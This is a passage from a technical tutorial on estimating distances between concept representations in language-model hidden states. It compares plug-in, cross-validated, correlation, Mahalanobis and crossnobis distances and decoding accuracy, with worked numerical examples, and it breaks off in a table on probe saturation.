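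The price is a larger random error. If the dimensions vary independently with variance 1, and v stands for 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, the variances of the two estimates are

plug-in: 2dv² + 4v × (true squared distance)

cross-validated with M parts: 2dv² × M/(M − 1) + 4v × (true squared distance)

The first term comes from multiplying noise by noise and the second from multiplying noise by the true difference. Cross-validation increases only the first term, because it leaves out the products of each part with itself. With two halves, M/(M − 1) is 2. The table gives the average of each estimate, with its standard deviation in brackets, for the example with a true squared distance of 16.

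| Texts per concept | Plug-in | Cross-validated, two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 97.9 (2.1) | 16 (2.8) |
| 100 and 2,000 | 59.0 (1.3) | 16 (1.6) |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 20.1 (0.27) | 16 (0.28) |

The extra scatter is tiny compared with the bias that cross-validation removes, and splitting the data into more parts reduces it further. With ten parts, the noise term is 11% larger than in the plug-in distance.

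The 4,096 dimensions of real hidden states are correlated. This does not change the bias, which depends only on the total variance V, but it increases the scatter. If the same total variance lay in only 100 directions, the bias at 100 texts per concept would still be 82, but the standard deviation of the cross-validated estimate for two identical concepts would rise from 2.6 to about 16.

Large distances are less precise than small ones because the second term of the variance grows with the true distance. Entries that share a concept also share its error, so an unlucky sample of texts about joy tends to shift the whole joy row in the same direction. Diedrichsen and colleagues put the correlation between two such entries at 0.25 when all the true distances are zero and the noise is equal.

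Plug-in distances are sometimes a better choice than cross-validated ones. When Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data with shared noise from one of their two models, plug-in distances identified the right model 65% of the time. Cross-validated distances did better with more than two parts, but worse with two. When the noise was independent and equal across conditions, plug-in distances were always more accurate, though the gap narrowed as the number of parts rose. The plug-in distance is a reasonable choice for a researcher who needs only the order of the distances and has equal counts, similar spreads and no shared errors. Most researchers cannot be sure of all three conditions, and a language model can read enough texts to keep any loss of accuracy from cross-validation small.

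### A test with 768 dimensions

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied how well simple classifiers detect references to gender, race, religion and age in the hidden states of six language models. Before applying their distance measure, the Mahalanobis separation, to the models, they tested it on simulated data where the true separation was known. The measure expresses distance in units of within-concept variation. In the hardest case, with 768 dimensions, 300 samples and a true separation of 0, the naive estimate was 3.24. A cross-fitted estimate, which multiplies the differences from two halves of the data as above, was 0.50.

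The formula accounts for the first number. If the 300 samples split evenly, each class has 150, and the expected squared distance is 768 × 2/150, or 10.24. Its square root is 3.2, so the entire reported separation is noise bias. By the paper's formula, if the classes were 3.24 apart, a classifier could rank a random text from one class above a random text from the other 99% of the time. The true figure is 50%.

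The cross-fitted estimate averages zero over many samples but scatters around zero in any one of them, which is why it came out at 0.50 here. A single split into halves of 75 per class gives the squared separation a standard deviation of about 0.74. Hai and Li averaged over four random splits, which should lower it to about 0.6. The squared value of 0.50 is 0.25, well within that range. Taking the square root also makes small errors look bigger, since 0.25 becomes 0.5 and 0.01 becomes 0.1. Negative values have no real square root, so they need a separate rule. If they are set to zero, the average unsquared separation stays above zero even though the squared one is unbiased. Researchers who want to average or test distances should therefore do so before taking the root.

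The cross-fitted estimate was also more accurate when the true separation was above zero. When there were many dimensions relative to the number of samples, the naive estimate was typically off by 75% of the true value and the cross-fitted one by 8%. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses the same method to correct a score that compares whole sets of representations, and needs only two independent repeats of each stimulus.

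### Why correlation distance is harder to correct

Noise affects correlation distance differently, pulling it towards 1. Independent errors in the two means leave the top of the correlation formula (the covariance) right on average but make both vectors longer, which enlarges the bottom, so the correlation shrinks towards 0. In many dimensions,

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(q₁ × q₂)

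where q is the share of a vector's squared length that is signal. For a concept mean with a true squared length of 64, V of 4,096 and 100 texts, the noise contributes about 41, so q is 64/105, or 0.61. Two concepts with a true correlation of 0.8, and hence a distance of 0.2, then appear to be 0.51 apart. Two concepts with a true correlation of −0.5, and a distance of 1.5, appear to be 1.30 apart. Noise has moved both values towards 1, and a ratio of 7.5 has become one of about 2.5.

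Noise also lowers correlations between brain activity patterns from scanning sessions on different days, as *A critical re-evaluation of fMRI signatures of motor sequence learning* points out, and the amount of noise varies between sessions.

A natural correction is to cross-validate each part of the fraction. The covariance between concept x in one half of the data and concept y in the other is unbiased. So is the covariance between the two halves of x, which estimates the squared length of x without the noise. Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy proposed a formula of this kind in 2018. However, a fraction with an unbiased numerator and denominator can still be biased. If the true denominator is 4 and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 6, then 1 divided by the estimate averages 0.33 instead of 0.25. When the signal is weak, the estimated denominator can also be near zero or negative, and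 the distance becomes huge or has no real value.

Researchers deal with the impossible correlations in different ways. *Sound feature representations decorrelate across the mouse auditory pathway* uses a correction of this type and clips anything outside the range from −1 to 1. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* keeps them and treats a correlation above 1 as evidence that the true one is near 1. The study of motor sequences avoids the fraction by using pattern component modelling, which describes signal and noise separately and computes how likely the data would be under each of 30 candidate correlations between 0 and 1. This handles the bias better than cross-validation alone, but it adds assumptions about the form of the signal and the noise.

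### Generalised cross-validation

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, improve on both the Euclidean and the correlation versions. They start by rewriting the cross-validated squared Euclidean distance. Let x₁ and x₂ be the means of one concept in the two halves, and y₁ and y₂ those of the other. Multiplying out the products shows that the cross-validated distance equals

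average of d²(x₁, y₂) and d²(x₂, y₁), minus average of d²(x₁, x₂) and d²(y₁, y₂)

where d² is the ordinary squared distance. The first average contains the true distance plus noise. The second contains noise alone, because the two halves of one concept differ only by noise. The formula ignores the distances between concepts within the same half, d²(x₁, y₁) and d²(x₂, y₂). If the errors of different concepts are unrelated, these contain exactly as much noise as the ones it uses. Caplette and Lippé therefore average all four distances between the concepts before subtracting the noise.

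Their generalised version uses more of the data, so its estimates vary less. In the example with 100 texts per concept and a true squared distance of 16, the standard deviation falls from 2.8 to 2.5. Within-class correction, an older method, goes further and compares every text with every other. It subtracts the average distance between texts of the same concept from the average distance between texts of different concepts. For squared Euclidean distance, this is equivalent to estimating V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂ from the spread of the texts and subtracting it from the plug-in value. The standard deviation in the example is 2.1, practically the same as for the plug-in distance.

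Caplette and Lippé cross-validate correlation distance without a denominator that can come close to zero, so their method needs no clipping. They standardise each half's vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then cross-validate the squared Euclidean distance between the standardised vectors. Dividing this distance by twice the number of dimensions gives the average correlation between two halves of the same concept minus the average correlation between different concepts.

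They acknowledge that this does not remove all the bias, and the running example shows the bias that remains. The table gives the expected values for the two pairs of concepts from the previous subsection, whose true distances are 0.2 and 1.5.

| Texts per concept | Plug-in, true 0.2 | Plug-in, true 1.5 | Cross-validated, true 0.2 | Cross-validated, true 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
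| 100 and 2,000 | 0.39 | 1.38 | 0.18 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.22 | 1.48 | 0.19 | 1.41 |

After cross-validation, noise shrinks correlation distances towards 0 by a common factor when the concepts have equal numbers of texts. The large distance is therefore still 7.5 times the small one, which is an improvement over the plug-in version. With unequal counts, the factor differs from pair to pair. Even two identical concepts, with 100 and 2,000 texts, would have an expected distance of about 0.05, compared with 0.23 for the plug-in version. Correlation distance therefore still depends on sample size, which gives researchers who use it a stronger reason to keep their counts equal.

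Caplette and Lippé tested the formulas on simulated data and on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The simulations had 306 sensors, 92 conditions and 20 trials in each of two sessions, with 500 runs at each noise level. All conditions shared a common pattern with five times the variance of the patterns specific to each condition, much like the offset in language models. They measured accuracy as the agreement between estimated and true distances in both size and order. The MEG data came from an earlier study of object recognition, and the true distances were unknown, so they measured reliability, the agreement between two recording sessions.

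The generalised Euclidean distance was more accurate than the standard cross-validated distance in the simulations, and slightly more reliable on the recordings. Within-class correction seemed slightly more accurate than the generalised distance at intermediate noise levels, as expected from its smaller scatter.

The correlation results are more instructive because the generalised version was more accurate than the 2018 formula but slightly less reliable. Caplette and Lippé traced the difference in reliability to clipping. When two conditions were easy to distinguish, the 2018 formula often produced values above 2, which the 2018 method cut to exactly 2. Both sessions then contained the same number, which counted as perfect agreement. Without the clipping, the 2018 formula's reliability dropped sharply, and the generalised version was more reliable most of the time.

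Within-class correction of the correlation distance was also more reliable than the generalised version, but much less accurate. It averages many correlations between single trials, which removes their scatter but not their heavy bias. In the running example, single texts have a signal share of 64/4,160, or 0.015, so a true distance of 0.2 would come out at about 0.003. Researchers using correlation distance should average the texts before computing the correlations.

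The generalised formulas require random partitions, so that x and y share no more error within a half than across halves. This requirement matters more for language models than for brains. Caplette and Lippé expect most experiments to satisfy it, because experimenters usually present conditions in random order. Researchers studying language models often violate it deliberately, by using the same set of topics for the texts about every concept and putting different topics in each half.

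### What independent halves require for a language model

Cross-validation removes the bias only if the errors in the two halves are unrelated, and putting different texts in each half does not guarantee this. Suppose each concept has its own 10 templates, and a researcher generates 10 texts from each template, for 100 texts per concept. Each hidden state then depends on the concept, the template and the individual text. If the template accounts for 20% of the variance in the running example, it adds an error variance of 0.2/10 per dimension to the concept's average, however many texts each template produces.

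If the researcher puts five texts from every template in each half, both halves contain the same template errors, and the product of those errors is positive. The remaining bias over two concepts and 4,096 dimensions is 4,096 × 2 × 0.02, or about 164, so a true squared distance of 16 comes out at about 180. Generating a thousand texts per template would not remove this bias. Putting five templates in one half and the other five in the other half brings the average estimate back to 16, but raises the standard deviation to about 7 because each half has only five independent templates. The number of templates therefore limits the precision more than the number of texts.

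When all the concepts share the same templates or topics, a topic that shifts every emotion's hidden states by the same amount cancels when the researcher subtracts one concept from another within a half. Part of a topic's effect may differ between emotions, as when an exam produces one kind of story about joy and another about fear, and subtraction does not remove that part. Splitting by topic keeps it from entering both halves. Hollowell's stories suit this split because all the emotions share the same topics. Putting 50 of the 100 topics in each half gives 600 stories per emotion per half.

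When the data are split by topic, the standard cross-validated formula is correct, but the generalised formula subtracts too much noise. Concepts within a half share their topics, so d²(x₁, y₁) contains less noise than d²(x₁, x₂), which the generalised formula subtracts. With 10 shared topics and the same 20% share of variance, the generalised formula would estimate a true squared distance of 16 as about −148.

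Hai and Li's data also come from a grid, which pairs each of 340 sentence contexts with markers from both groups, such as "man" and "woman". They tested their classifiers with grouped folds, keeping all sentences from one context in the same fold. Assigning sentences to folds at random raised the classifiers' scores by at most 0.011, because each context occurred equally often with both groups and so could not be used to predict the group. Natural text lacks this balance, and Hai and Li recommend grouped folds as the default.

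Repeated texts can increase false positives. When Hai and Li tested their detection procedure on features that were pure noise, the false-positive rate was at most about 4%. It rose to 12% when they drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of only 680, so that some appeared more than once. Near-duplicates, such as several paraphrases of one story, carry a similar risk, as do several tokens from the same text if a researcher counts them as separate samples.

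Splitting the data protects only against errors that differ between the halves. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences into more natural ones, then measured the separations again with the same cross-fitting. The separations fell to about half their original size or less, from 18.8 to 7.6 for age in GPT-2 Small and from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B. The original estimates were free of noise bias, but they described only the template sentences, which vary much less than natural text.

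Splitting by source addresses this more directly. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* has two story sets, each written by a different model. If one half of the split came from each set, the distance would reflect only the differences between emotions that both sets share. If both halves came from the same set, it could also reflect the writing habits of the model that wrote it. Hollowell's stories all come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so no split of them can separate how a model represents grief from how Claude writes about it.

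## Mahalanobis distance and within-concept variation

Cross-validation corrects the size of a distance, but it still gives every direction in the hidden state the same weight. A gap of 2 between the means for joy and calm separates the two emotions well along a direction where texts about joy hardly differ from one another. Along a direction where texts about joy differ by 10, the same gap separates them badly, because many of those texts lie nearer the mean for calm. Mahalanobis distance measures each gap in units of the spread:

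squared Mahalanobis distance = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

Here x and y are the two concept means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the within-concept variation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each dimension, and its other entries measure how much each pair of dimensions varies together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the dimensions vary independently, the formula squares the difference between the means in each dimension, divides it by that dimension's variance, and adds up the results.

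In the earlier example, joy is at (5, 4), calm at (4, 1), anger at (0, 5) and sadness at (1, 1). The first number can represent pleasantness and the second intensity. The table gives unsquared distances under two assumptions. In the first, texts about the same emotion differ mostly in intensity, with a variance of 4 for intensity and 1 for pleasantness. In the second, the variances are swapped.

| Pair | People's rating | Euclidean | Mahalanobis, texts vary in intensity | Mahalanobis, texts vary in pleasantness |
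|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy–calm | 3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| joy–anger | 8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| joy–sadness | 9 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| calm–anger | 7 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| calm–sadness | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| anger–sadness | 4 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The concept means are the same in all three columns. Mahalanobis distance matches these raters' judgments better than Euclidean distance does if the texts vary in something the raters mostly ignored, and much worse if the texts vary in something the raters cared about.

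The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix also affect the distance. Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 across texts, and their correlation is 0.8. A difference of (1, 1) fits this correlation because both dimensions change in the same direction, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.1. The squared distance is 10 for a difference of (1, −1), which has the same length but changes the dimensions in opposite directions.

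Any invertible covariance matrix can be written as Σ = CCᵀ, and the Mahalanobis distance between x and y is then the Euclidean distance between C⁻¹x and C⁻¹y. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty industrial products, gives a short proof. This change of coordinates, called whitening, makes the within-concept spread equal to 1 in every direction.

### Computing the crossnobis distance

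The plug-in Mahalanobis distance has the same noise bias as the Euclidean one. The crossnobis distance removes it by taking the two differences from independent halves of the texts:

crossnobis distance = (x₁ − y₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x₂ − y₂)

With more than two parts, a researcher averages this product over all pairs of different parts. The full procedure for K concepts and M parts follows.

1. Choose a layer, take one vector per text, and divide the texts of every concept into M parts, keeping texts that share a topic, template or source in the same part.
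2. Average the vectors for each concept within each part.
3. Subtract from each text's vector the average for its own concept and part. Pool the leftover deviations over all concepts and parts, multiply each one by its own transpose, add up the resulting matrices, and divide by the number of texts minus K × M. This gives the sample covariance S.
4. Regularise S, for instance by mixing it with a simpler matrix, and invert the result.
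5. For each pair of concepts and each pair of different parts, compute the product in the formula.
6. Average over the pairs of parts and keep any negative values.

As Caplette and Lippé note, whitening the vectors and then computing the cross-validated Euclidean distance gives the same result as computing the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance directly, and is usually faster. Dividing the distance by the number of dimensions helps when layers or models differ in width, and rsatoolbox does this for its Mahalanobis distances.

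Suppose the difference between joy and calm is (1.7, 2.3) in one half of the texts and (0.5, 3.9) in the other, with variances of 1 and 4. The crossnobis distance is 1.7 × 0.5 / 1 + 2.3 × 3.9 / 4, or 3.09. Averaging the two differences before squaring and dividing by the variances gives 3.61, while the true value is 3.25.

Step 3 pools all the concepts because one concept rarely has enough texts to estimate its own covariance matrix. Pooling assumes every concept varies in the same way. If texts about surprise vary twice as much as texts about boredom, the pooled matrix overstates the spread for boredom and understates it for surprise. Giving each pair of concepts its own covariance matrix would avoid this, but then each entry in the dissimilarity matrix would have a different unit.

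### More dimensions than texts

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 150 texts for each of two concepts, the deviations from the concept means span at most 298 independent directions. The estimated variance is zero in the other 3,798 directions, so the matrix lacks the inverse that the Mahalanobis formula requires.

A reliable covariance estimate needs many more texts than dimensions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many texts as dimensions, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The formula then magnifies squared differences almost twelvefold in the direction with the smallest estimate, which is small only by chance. On average, for normally distributed data, the inverse of the sample covariance is too large by a factor of ν / (ν − d − 1), where ν is the divisor in step 3. For 171 concepts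 with 100 texts each in two halves, the factor is 1.32. This factor is the same for every pair, so it does not affect their order, but the random errors in the inverse do.

Shrinkage, the usual remedy, replaces the sample covariance S with a mixture:

regularised covariance = (1 − λ) S + λ T

The target T is a simpler matrix, such as the identity matrix multiplied by the average variance or a diagonal matrix of the separate variances. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula that estimates from the data the λ that minimizes expected squared error. It gives a larger λ when the entries of S are unreliable and a smaller one when S differs clearly from T.

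Shrinking the covariance estimate towards the identity matrix moves Mahalanobis distance closer to Euclidean distance. The table shows the weight that a squared difference gets in two directions when the average variance is 1. The estimated variance is 10 in the first direction and 0 in the second, along which the texts never varied.

| λ | Weight, variance 10 | Weight, variance 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
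| 0 | 0.10 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some researchers instead add a small fixed number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates a covariance at each layer from the hidden states of 600 prompts, adds 0.001 to every variance, and uses the inverse to compute a whitened cosine similarity between two directions in the model. The similarity falls from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30. But 600 prompts span at most 599 dimensions, and the hidden states of current language models have thousands. The inverse gives a weight of 1,000 to any part of the two directions outside that span, so the constant may affect the similarity as much as the prompts do.

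The diagonal-only version sets all covariances to zero and divides each dimension by its own standard deviation. It needs few texts and controls outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised word vectors in a similar way, but they used the spread over all tokens instead of the spread within a concept. The diagonal-only version ignores correlations, so in the example with two correlated dimensions it would give (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same squared distance of 2.

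A third option is to project the hidden states onto the 50 or 100 directions in which they vary most and compute the full Mahalanobis distance there. The covariance matrix is then small enough to estimate well. But the projection discards the directions with little variation, which Mahalanobis distance would have weighted most heavily. The choice of directions also still depends on Euclidean length, because it is based on variance in the original coordinates.

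Mahalanobis distance improves on Euclidean distance only if the variation has some structure. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) simulated brain recordings and counted how often each distance identified the correct model. When the noise was independent across recording channels, the crossnobis distance was right 62.3% of the time and squared Euclidean distance 63.2%. When the noise was correlated, crossnobis did better, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of cross-validation from that of weighting by the covariance. In language models, within-concept variation is strongly correlated across dimensions, which favours the weighting if there are enough texts to estimate the covariance.

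### Changes of coordinates

Exact Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. If every hidden state h becomes Ah + t, the difference between two means becomes A(x − y) and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so A cancels with its inverse in the formula. For example, multiplying every pleasantness score by 10 changes the difference between joy and calm from (1, 3) to (10, 3) and raises the variance of pleasantness from 1 to 100. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 100/100 + 9/4 = 3.25, as before, while the Euclidean distance rises from 3.2 to 10.4.

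Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measures by which transformations leave them unchanged. Shifts and rotations don't change Euclidean distances. Cosines between directions are also unchanged by uniform rescaling, but stretching one axis can change them. They argue that a claim about a model should hold in every coordinate system in which the model computes the same function.

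Two experiments from 2026 show that cosine similarities and nearest neighbours can depend on the choice of coordinates. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible linear map to the last hidden layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and changed the final classifier to undo the map, so all the predictions stayed the same. The cosine similarity between two images still changed by 0.13 on average, and each image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a network trained on photographs, the cosines changed by 0.05 and the neighbours changed about as much as in the digit network.

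Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran a similar test on language models. Picozzi applied a separate random invertible map to each model's hidden states, at nine strengths of distortion, and measured how well 21 pairs of models agreed. As the distortion grew, agreement between the models' matrices of cosine distances fell steadily. Distances between the models' next-token predictions did not change, because the maps preserve every prediction.

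A model's outputs therefore do not determine its cosine or Euclidean distances. Two models could answer every question identically and still differ in how closely their cosine matrices match human ratings, so a researcher who finds a match has learned something about one particular set of trained weights. Yao and colleagues accept that the match is a fact about the model, but want to see it hold across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that run.

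The experiments do not show that the coordinates of trained models are arbitrary. Before any distortion, the mid-layer cosine matrices of ten separately trained models had an average rank correlation of 0.62, so training seems to push models towards similar geometries. A real transformer also cannot compensate for most of these maps by adjusting its weights, so an extra step has to reverse them. This is because the rescaling step in Gemma 2 and Llama uses each hidden state's ordinary length, and a stretch along one axis changes that length in a way that later weights cannot undo. Yao and colleagues do point out that the architecture allows almost any map on the query and key vectors, which attention uses to match tokens. Cosines between those vectors are hard to defend, but this freedom does not affect the hidden states that most studies of concepts use.

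Invariance alone does not make Mahalanobis distance the right measure. If Σ is the covariance of the concept means, the distance is still invariant, but it is useless whenever there are more dimensions than concepts. Every pair among 171 emotions would then have a squared distance of exactly 340, or 2 × (171 − 1), whatever the model had learned. Yao and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues for a general version of this problem, which affects similarity measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. Estimating Σ from the variation within concepts avoids the problem, but regularising Σ means the distance is no longer exactly invariant, because adding a small multiple of the identity matrix has a different effect in different coordinate systems.

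### An inner product from the output vocabulary

A covariance matrix can also come from the model's vocabulary. A language model has an output vector γ for each token, and it scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix A, and the hidden states by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every score unchanged. Training affects the vectors only through these scores, so it does not determine how to measure length or angle.

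They choose one by a principle about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are an example, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all the combinations. Park and colleagues require the directions for such concepts to be at right angles. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one of the concepts reveals nothing about the other. This leads to a family of solutions, and they use the simplest:

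inner product of u and v = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors over the vocabulary. They say that they have no principle for preferring this member of the family over the others.

They tested it on Llama 2 with 27 concepts, such as singular versus plural and English versus French. For all but one concept, differences between matched words lined up with a common direction better than differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as the verb forms, were not. They did not study intermediate layers, which most comparisons with human data use.

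This formula applies to token vectors. Hidden states transform the opposite way, so the corresponding squared distance for a difference Δ between two final hidden states is Δᵀ Cov(γ) Δ, with no inverse. This is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the change in token scores when one hidden state replaces the other. It gives the most weight to directions that affect the model's predictions, whereas the within-concept Mahalanobis distance gives the least weight to directions in which texts vary. Picozzi's measure has nearly the same form but weights each token by its probability in the given context. It predicted very accurately how much a small change to a hidden state would alter the next-token predictions.

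*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* questions what the right angles show. It applied the same whitening to Gemma 2B's token vectors and found that words for joy were spread around zero on the axis for sadness, though one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories of random nouns and untrained random vectors showed the same pattern. Whitening makes the vectors exactly orthogonal when there are at least as many dimensions as words. With fewer dimensions, the vectors still tend towards orthogonality, since two random vectors with 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

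The critique in *Intricacies* cannot explain why Park and colleagues' related concepts stayed correlated. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also found that, in Gemma 2B, the step from a category to one of its members was nearly at right angles to the category, and that shuffling the categories clearly weakened this. However, a model based only on which words appear together reproduced the pattern. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses the same inner product to compare language concepts, treats values near zero as a sign of separability. Whitening easily produces such values, so the clear departures from zero are better evidence.

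### Is within-concept variation noise?

In brain recordings, Σ mostly reflects scanner noise, the participant's breathing and other variation unrelated to the stimulus. Dividing out this variation is uncontroversial and often makes distances more reliable. In a language model, Σ reflects differences between texts that a reader would notice. The main disagreement about using Mahalanobis distance on concepts is whether to divide out those differences.

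Dividing by within-concept variation makes the distance reflect how easily two concepts can be told apart. If the spread is normally distributed and the same for every concept, the Mahalanobis distance between two concepts increases with the accuracy of the best linear classifier, as Schütt and colleagues note for brain data. A large gap between two concepts is of little use to later layers if their individual texts often overlap. Much of the variation is also irrelevant to people's judgements. For example, stories about relief may refer to the past more often than stories about joy, because relief follows an earlier event. Tense varies widely within both sets, so Mahalanobis distance gives this difference little weight. This is appropriate because a person asked how different joy and relief are is unlikely to consider tense.

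The same reasoning applies to variation between people. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares a model's average scores on five moral values with those of 1,282 Norwegians, using the covariance between respondents. A model that differs from the average in a way Norwegians often do counts as closer than one that differs in a way they rarely do. This makes the measure suitable for testing whether the model resembles some plausible Norwegian. The covariance is also easy to estimate because there are only five scores.

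The argument against dividing by within-concept variation is that this variation is part of the concept. Texts about surprise range from birthday parties to car crashes, and texts about pride from quiet satisfaction to arrogance. If many emotions vary this much in pleasantness, Σ has a large variance in that direction, and Mahalanobis distance shrinks differences in pleasantness, which people rely on most when they compare emotions. The last column of the first table shows the resulting fall in rank correlation, from 0.60 to 0.03. *Intricacies* makes a related objection to whitening by vocabulary covariance, arguing that a transformation that makes opposites look unrelated is a poor tool for studying models.

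A 1989 experiment by Lance Rips suggests that people use both kinds of distance. Rips asked participants about a round object three inches across, which is between the sizes of a large coin and a small pizza. They tended to judge it more similar to the coin but more likely to be a pizza, since pizzas vary more in size than coins do. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman later found this split only when participants had to explain their reasoning, so it may not be general. Rips's result still suggests that a distance scaled by variation fits judgements of category membership better than ratings of similarity. Crossnobis could not reproduce the result, because it uses one pooled covariance and so treats coins and pizzas as equally variable.

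Researchers can often avoid the choice by controlling what goes into Σ. They could have a model retell each story with a different setting, tense and narrator but the same emotional events, and estimate Σ only from differences between retellings. Pleasantness and intensity would then keep their full weight. They could also model the unwanted variation separately. In *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017) showed people the same faces from two angles while scanning their brains. The angle strongly affected the distances, so they fitted one constant for pairs of images from the same angle and another for pairs from different angles.

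Scaling by variation also makes the distance depend on the choice of texts. Hai and Li found smaller separations after paraphrasing their templates, probably in part because the new sentences were more varied. Greater variety enlarges Σ even if the concept means stay the same, in which case the Euclidean distance between the true means would not change. A researcher who compares Mahalanobis distances across models should therefore use the same texts for all of them.

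## Decoding accuracy used as a distance

Mahalanobis distance increases with how well a linear classifier can tell two concepts apart. Some researchers train the classifier directly, without the covariance matrix, and enter its accuracy in the dissimilarity matrix. For one pair of concepts, such as joy and calm, the procedure has five steps.

1. Take one hidden state per text at the chosen layer, and drop texts at random from the larger set until both emotions have the same number.
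2. Set aside some of the texts for testing, often a fifth, and keep texts that share a topic or template on the same side of the split.
3. Standardise each dimension, using the means and standard deviations of the training texts only.
4. Train a linear classifier, also called a linear probe, on the training texts. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and assigns the text to joy if the total is above a threshold and to calm if it is below.
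5. Enter the share of test texts that the classifier gets right in the matrix.

A matrix of 171 emotions needs 14,535 such classifiers. Most researchers use either logistic regression, which fits the weights that make the correct labels most probable, or a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between the two sets. Many also repeat the split so that every text is in the test set once. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) does this with five splits, then shuffles the labels and repeats the procedure to find how high accuracy can get by chance.

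Decoding accuracy is measured on texts that the classifier was not trained on, so errors in its weights can't inflate accuracy the way errors in the means inflate a plug-in distance. If a model does not distinguish two concepts, accuracy averages 0.5 regardless of the number of dimensions. Accuracy also has a clear meaning. Later layers work largely with weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, so high accuracy shows that a later layer could pick up the distinction.

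High decoding accuracy does not show that a later layer uses the distinction, or that the distinction is the one the researcher had in mind. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated texts that called for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model. Differences in format between the three sets of texts fully explained this accuracy.

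### From distance to accuracy

Suppose the hidden states for two concepts form normally distributed clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, and let Δ be the Mahalanobis distance between the means x and y. The best possible classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹(x − y). On the resulting scores, the two means are Δ standard deviations apart, and the best threshold is halfway between them. The classifier gets a text wrong only if its score lies more than Δ/2 standard deviations from its own mean in the direction of the other one. Therefore

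best accuracy = Φ(Δ/2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

| Mahalanobis distance | Best accuracy | Expected errors in 200 test texts | Chance of no errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 62 | about 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 32 | about 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 13 | about 0 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.9987 | 0.3 | 76% |
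| 8 | 0.99997 | 0.006 | 99% |

Increasing the distance between two concepts from 1 to 2 raises decoding accuracy by 15 points, while increasing it from 4 to 8 raises accuracy by about 2. If one pair of concepts is 6 apart and another is 8 apart, both classifiers will get all 200 test texts right about three times in four, and the two pairs will be tied in the matrix. In *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues gave this ceiling effect as a reason to compare language models by distances instead of decoding accuracy.

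Distances this large occur in language models. Hai and Li's separation for age in GPT-2 Small fell from 18.8 to 7.6 after their paraphrasing. The formula gives an accuracy above 0.9999 for both values, so a classifier's accuracy would have barely changed.

### Saturation in trained models

Wilam (*Calibrated concept profiles*, 2026) studied how a small code model, OpenCoder-1.5B, represents Python constructs. For each of 164 constructs, a linear probe had to distinguish the construct in its normal role from the same word used elsewhere, such as a *for* that starts a loop from a *for* in a comment. The test prompts used code structures that did not appear in training.

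| Training so far | Median accuracy | Constructs at 0.99 or above |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.653 | 0 |
| 4 billion tokens | 0.998 | 145–148 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.999 | 145–148 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 0.999 | 145–148 |

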